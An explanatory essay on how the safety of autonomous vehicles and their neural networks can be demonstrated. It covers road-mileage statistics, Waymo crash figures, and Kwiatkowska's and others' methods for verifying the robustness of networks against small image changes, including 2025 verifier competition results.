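It would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to show that autonomous vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that in 2013 human drivers in the United States caused 77 reported injuries but only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's death rate is *r* per mile and each mile is independent, the probability of no deaths in *N* miles is (1 − *r*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*rN*). At the human death rate, this falls to 5% when *N* is about 275 million. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is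 below the human one, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from RAND's study. If there were one death, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles.

Demonstrating a definite improvement takes even longer. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), which objects that such estimates use statistics unsuited to small numbers of crashes.

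Less serious crashes are much more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent study of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At 25 miles an hour, the human rate is about one crash in 10,000 hours, so Kwiatkowska's sample requirement of less than 0.001 per hour looks lenient.

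*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's own figures from September 2026, which cover 271 million driverless miles. In a statement quoted by Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company claims 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance. The reduction in serious crashes is 95%, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

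In March 2026 Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a reduction of 35, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 38. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high, though still well below the human rate. The category also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show that there were no deaths, as the 275-million-mile calculation requires.

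The comparisons with human drivers have weaknesses too. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The advantage also seems to vary by city, and Carscoops (2026) identifies Austin as the exception in *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so these miles make Waymo look safer in any count of injuries per mile. This matters less for the IIHS figures, which count crashes.

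Even so, this is strong evidence that the sensors, software and brakes work together in real traffic, including in situations that nobody thought to specify. No proof about a network can supply such evidence, because a proof covers only a model and only the property that somebody wrote down.

But a road record, like accuracy, is an average and has some of the same gaps. It applies to the streets, weather and software that produced it, and it is available only after people have shared the road with the car. An engineer can complete a proof before the first journey, and the proof covers every input in the specified range, including one that might occur once in a billion miles. These advantages matter more for a fleet than for human drivers because the fleet's cars share software. The mileage calculation treats each mile as independent, but a faulty update could affect every car on the same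 day.

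## What guarantees did she propose for neural networks, and how have they fared?

In the 2019 version of her Royal Society lecture, Kwiatkowska proposed proving that the label a network gives an image stays the same when the image changes slightly. This is narrower than proving that a network always recognises a red light, which can't be done because nobody can write down what makes an image a red light.

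A network *f* is locally robust at an image *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every image *y* in a region *η* around *x*. The region is usually every image within some distance of *x*, which can be measured in several ways. One measure is the largest change to any single colour value, so a small limit allows every pixel to change a little. Another is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a limit allows either small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

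Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labelled every image "green" would be locally robust everywhere. The property is useful only if the original label is right and a person would give every image in the region the same label. Huang and colleagues state the second condition as an assumption and leave the user to choose a region that satisfies it.

### Searching the region

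Huang and colleagues' method, which Kwiatkowska presented in her 2017 keynote, searches the region in steps. Starting from *x*, the program repeatedly changes selected values by a fixed amount and checks the label, until the steps cover the region. If the label never changes, the region contains no adversarial example, provided each step is small enough that any label change within it would also appear at one of its ends.

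The guarantee depends on that proviso. A search in steps of a single colour level can't miss anything, because a digital image has no values in between, but it is impractical. With larger steps, checking that the proviso holds is intractable for a network of realistic size.

Checking a grid of points around an input can miss nearby points that the network labels differently, as the team's smallest experiment showed. The team trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units to tell whether a point lay above or below a curve, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then took the point (3.59, 1.11), let each coordinate move by up to 1, and checked the eight surrounding grid points. All eight had the same label, but the region also contained points with the other label. The program found one when it repeated the search in the first hidden layer, where its steps were finer.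 The method therefore works layer by layer, using Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetical constraints, to help choose steps in each layer that account for those in the layer before.

On larger networks, the team searched only part of the region. For handwritten digits, they varied at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first layer, and for most images varying 100 or fewer was enough to change the label. When they varied at most 40, the program could follow the search through to the output and report images as safe.

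They also tried two photographs of street signs on VGG16, the network with 138 million weights. VGG16 classified one as a "bird house" after changes to 6,346 values in its second layer. The program reported the other as safe against changes to 20,000 values. "Safe" meant much less here than it did in the definition, because those values were only 0.6% of the layer and the program treated the features of an image as independent to keep the search manageable.

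### Bounding the safe radius

The maximal safe radius is the largest distance around an image within which no adversarial example exists. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) compute upper and lower bounds on it in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

Suppose the network's top class leads the next by 0.6, and this lead can shrink by at most 3 per unit of distance. The lead can't disappear within a distance of 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the radius is at least 0.2. If someone finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5, the radius is at most 0.5.

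To close the gap, Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning at every point of a grid laid over the region, and find the nearest grid point with a different label. If the lead at each grid point is large enough to rule out a change of label in the space around it, the true radius is smaller than the distance to that nearest point by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell.

But the grid is enormous. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With straight-line distance, protecting a distance of 0.2 around each point requires grid steps smaller than two colour levels. Even with only three possible settings for each value, the grid would have more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ points.

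Wu and colleagues therefore search the grid with a version of the two-player game that Wicker and colleagues had used to attack the traffic-light network. One search algorithm gradually lowers the upper bound and another raises the lower bound, so a user can stop at any time and still have both bounds. In a second version of the game, the player who chooses where to change the image tries to keep the label from changing by confining the changes to the most robust part. In their illustration, changing two pixels can fool the network if they may be anywhere in the image, but it takes five if they must all be on the grass.

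Wu and colleagues tested networks for handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs, and the Nexar traffic-light network. Their upper bounds were competitive with those from the best attack methods, which offer no guarantee. The lower bound is harder to rely on because it needs a limit on how fast the lead can shrink. They acknowledge that a tight limit is difficult to estimate, so they choose a step size instead and show how small it would have to be. A loose limit weakens the guarantee. If engineers could only prove a limit of 30 in the example, instead of 3, the guaranteed radius would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

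### Uncertainty about the network

Kwiatkowska wrote on a 2019 slide, "Requiring that no adversarial examples exist too strict!" She wanted the guarantee to account for how the network had learned. Many settings of the weights may fit a finite training set about equally well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which also provides a measure of its uncertainty.

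The requirement then becomes

Prob(∃*y* ∈ *η* such that *f*(*y*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *D*) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* is the training data. If *ε* is 0.05, at least 95% of the possible networks, weighted by their probability, must have no adversarial example in the region. Each of those networks still has to meet the strict requirement. The formula does not give the chance that a random speck of dirt will change the label.

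The method comes from Cardelli and colleagues' *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, published in 2019, after the lecture. It applies statistical model checking, which Kwiatkowska's group had used for pacemakers. The program draws a set of weights at random, checks whether the resulting network has an adversarial example in the region, and repeats. The estimate is the share of sampled networks that have one.

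Hoeffding's bound, the formula from the pacemaker study, requires 738 samples for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each sample is a separate verification problem. At 100 seconds each, one image would take more than 20 hours.

Cardelli and colleagues reduce the number of samples by using Massart's bound, a sharper formula that requires fewer samples when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. For a true probability of 0.05, it gives about 184. Because the program doesn't know the true probability in advance, it updates its estimate, and the number of samples it still needs, as results come in, which makes the actual total somewhat higher than 184. If the probability is near one half, the method saves almost no samples.

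The exact distribution over the weights is often impossible to compute, so researchers approximate it, and the guarantee applies to the approximation. If they check each sampled network with an attack instead of a proof, they may miss adversarial examples and overestimate the network's safety.

In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a talk in Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska (2025) repeated that the total ban was too strict. By then her group could compute guaranteed bounds for some Bayesian networks, including one for detecting pneumonia in small medical images. She said this work had "limited scalability" and needed more progress.

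### What verifiers can do now

Progress has been much faster for ordinary networks with fixed weights. Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for seven tools.

Most of the best tools now calculate a range for the values in each layer and carry these ranges through to the output. Suppose the input *x* to a unit lies between −1 and 3, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero. The tool can replace the unit's bent graph with a straight upper limit, ¾(*x* + 1), which is easy to pass on to the next layer. The limit is loose in the middle. At *x* = 0 it gives 0.75, while the true output is zero. If the final range is too wide to prove anything, the tool splits the problem into the case where *x* is negative and the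 case where it isn't, and the looseness disappears in both. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the tool has to choose carefully which units to split.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main part of the competition, or 95%. This slightly overstates the field's progress, because 1,080 of the cases involved tiny networks for classifying sentences. The table shows the winner's results on some of the other tasks, including three from the competition's second track. "Refuted" means it found a counterexample.

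| Task | Weights per network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |

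The aircraft networks have 300 units each, the size Reluplex handled in 2017. Checks on them originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a time limit of under two minutes per case.

A network's size is not a reliable guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every case for VGG16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel, but left three-eighths of the cases undecided for transformers with about 70,000 weights. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a simple on-off unit. The α,β-CROWN team had itself proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet tests and removed easy cases from them, so a random selection would probably have given better results.

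The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to Kwiatkowska's lecture. The networks were up to 96% accurate on German signs, yet the winner could not prove any of their decisions robust. At least seven of the nine cases with the smallest permitted change had a counterexample, so the fault there was in the networks, not the verifier. These networks use weights of only +1 and −1 to save energy, so they may be more fragile than others.

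### Errors in the verifiers

Verification tools can give wrong answers. In the CIFAR-100 test, NNV reported 190 of the 200 cases as robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 cases. NNV still came first on this test under the strictest scoring rule, because the organisers could not reproduce the counterexamples exactly on their own hardware. When they allowed for a rounding error of one in a million, NNV lost points for 19 wrong answers. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

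Usually nobody knows the right answer to a hard case, so errors like these can go unnoticed. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this problem by building networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. In one design, the first layers turn every image in the region into the same list of numbers, so every image gets the same label whatever the later layers do. A verifier that doesn't detect this has to work through all the later layers.

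They ran five leading verifiers on 225 such cases, with ten minutes for each. α,β-CROWN did best, solving 193. Several tools wrongly reported some networks as not robust, mostly because of rounding when the region reached almost to the nearest adversarial example. Such mistakes are inconvenient but err on the side of caution. In a separate test with networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found a more serious fault, a bug that made a popular verifier declare some of them robust. The developers have since fixed it.

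The usual remedy in formal verification is for a tool to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Beyond pixels

In her 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska said that the size and complexity of networks were still a problem, and that industry's use of certification was lagging behind the growth of the models. She added that methods should ideally handle meaningful changes to a scene instead of changes to pixels.

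Huang and colleagues wanted from the start to cover scratches, weather and camera angles, but these are hard to describe mathematically. Turning a camera by one degree changes almost every pixel, often by a large amount, so a region big enough to include the new image would also include many meaningless ones. The 2025 competition had a test based on camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 cases.

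One part of her recent work puts a neural network inside a probabilistic model of the kind that PRISM analyses, and examines the outcome rather than the image. In her example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road or go back to the pavement. A network trained on video data predicts what the pedestrian intends, and the car speeds up or slows down accordingly. To cover the worst case, the model treats the pedestrian as an opponent who knows everything and tries to cause a crash. The algorithm looks for the driving strategy that makes a crash least likely.

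The pedestrian's position can vary continuously, so the model has infinitely many states. The algorithm uses the network's weights to divide these states into regions where the network's prediction stays the same. It then computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the best strategy. The model includes the network itself, along with its actual mistakes, whereas Calinescu's approach treats a network's errors as random.

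This is much closer to the sample requirement in the 2019 lecture, a crash probability below 0.001. But the network in the model takes four numbers as input, the pedestrian's coordinates at two successive moments. The guarantee doesn't cover the separate step of finding the pedestrian in the camera image.

### Does local robustness make a car safe?

The main objection to all this work, and a correct one, is that proving a network robust around single images does not prove that a car is safe. A proof for every image in a test set does not cover the next image the camera takes. A car could in theory check each image as it arrived, but the competition allowed 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 case, and a car that processes ten images a second has a tenth of a second for each. Even if the check were fast enough, it would show only that the label was stable, so a network that labelled a red light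 green, and kept that label under small changes to the image, would still pass.

In 2025, Kwiatkowska described robustness certification as a "crucial part of safety assurance, pre-deployment", and concluded that the field needs integrated processes for validation and assurance, "not just (probabilistic) verification". On this view, failing a local robustness check is informative, as with the traffic signs, but passing one shows little about whether the whole vehicle is safe.

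The objection is stronger against the hope that enough certification will eventually produce a safe network. If verification fails, engineers have to retrain the network and try again. In 2019 Kwiatkowska said that the field needed synthesis as well as verification. Synthesis here means training a network to be robust by construction. Her group has since shown that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, no learning algorithm can efficiently learn any non-trivial concept robustly. Robust learning is possible for simple concepts and well-behaved distributions, but street scenes don't meet either condition.

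### Trust and accountability

Kwiatkowska ended the 2019 lecture with issues that no proof about a network would settle, such as the social signals between drivers. She also asked how anyone could establish accountability for an accident when the decision came from a black box. A certificate could at least record what the manufacturer had checked before the car went on the road.

She treated trust as a problem mathematics could help with, and said that quantitative verification for it was already being developed. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019), by Huang, Kwiatkowska and Maciej Olejnik, sets out a logic for trust. It defines trust as one agent's subjective judgement of whether another is able and willing to complete a task, which may lead the first to rely on the second. The logic adds beliefs, goals and intentions to the temporal logic used in probabilistic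 model checking. It can express, for example, that a passenger will eventually trust a car, with at least a given probability, to complete a journey safely.

No algorithm can check every statement in this logic, although algorithms exist for restricted versions of it. Building the model is probably the harder problem, because someone has to specify the passenger's beliefs and how they change with experience. Those are at least as difficult to define as a red light.
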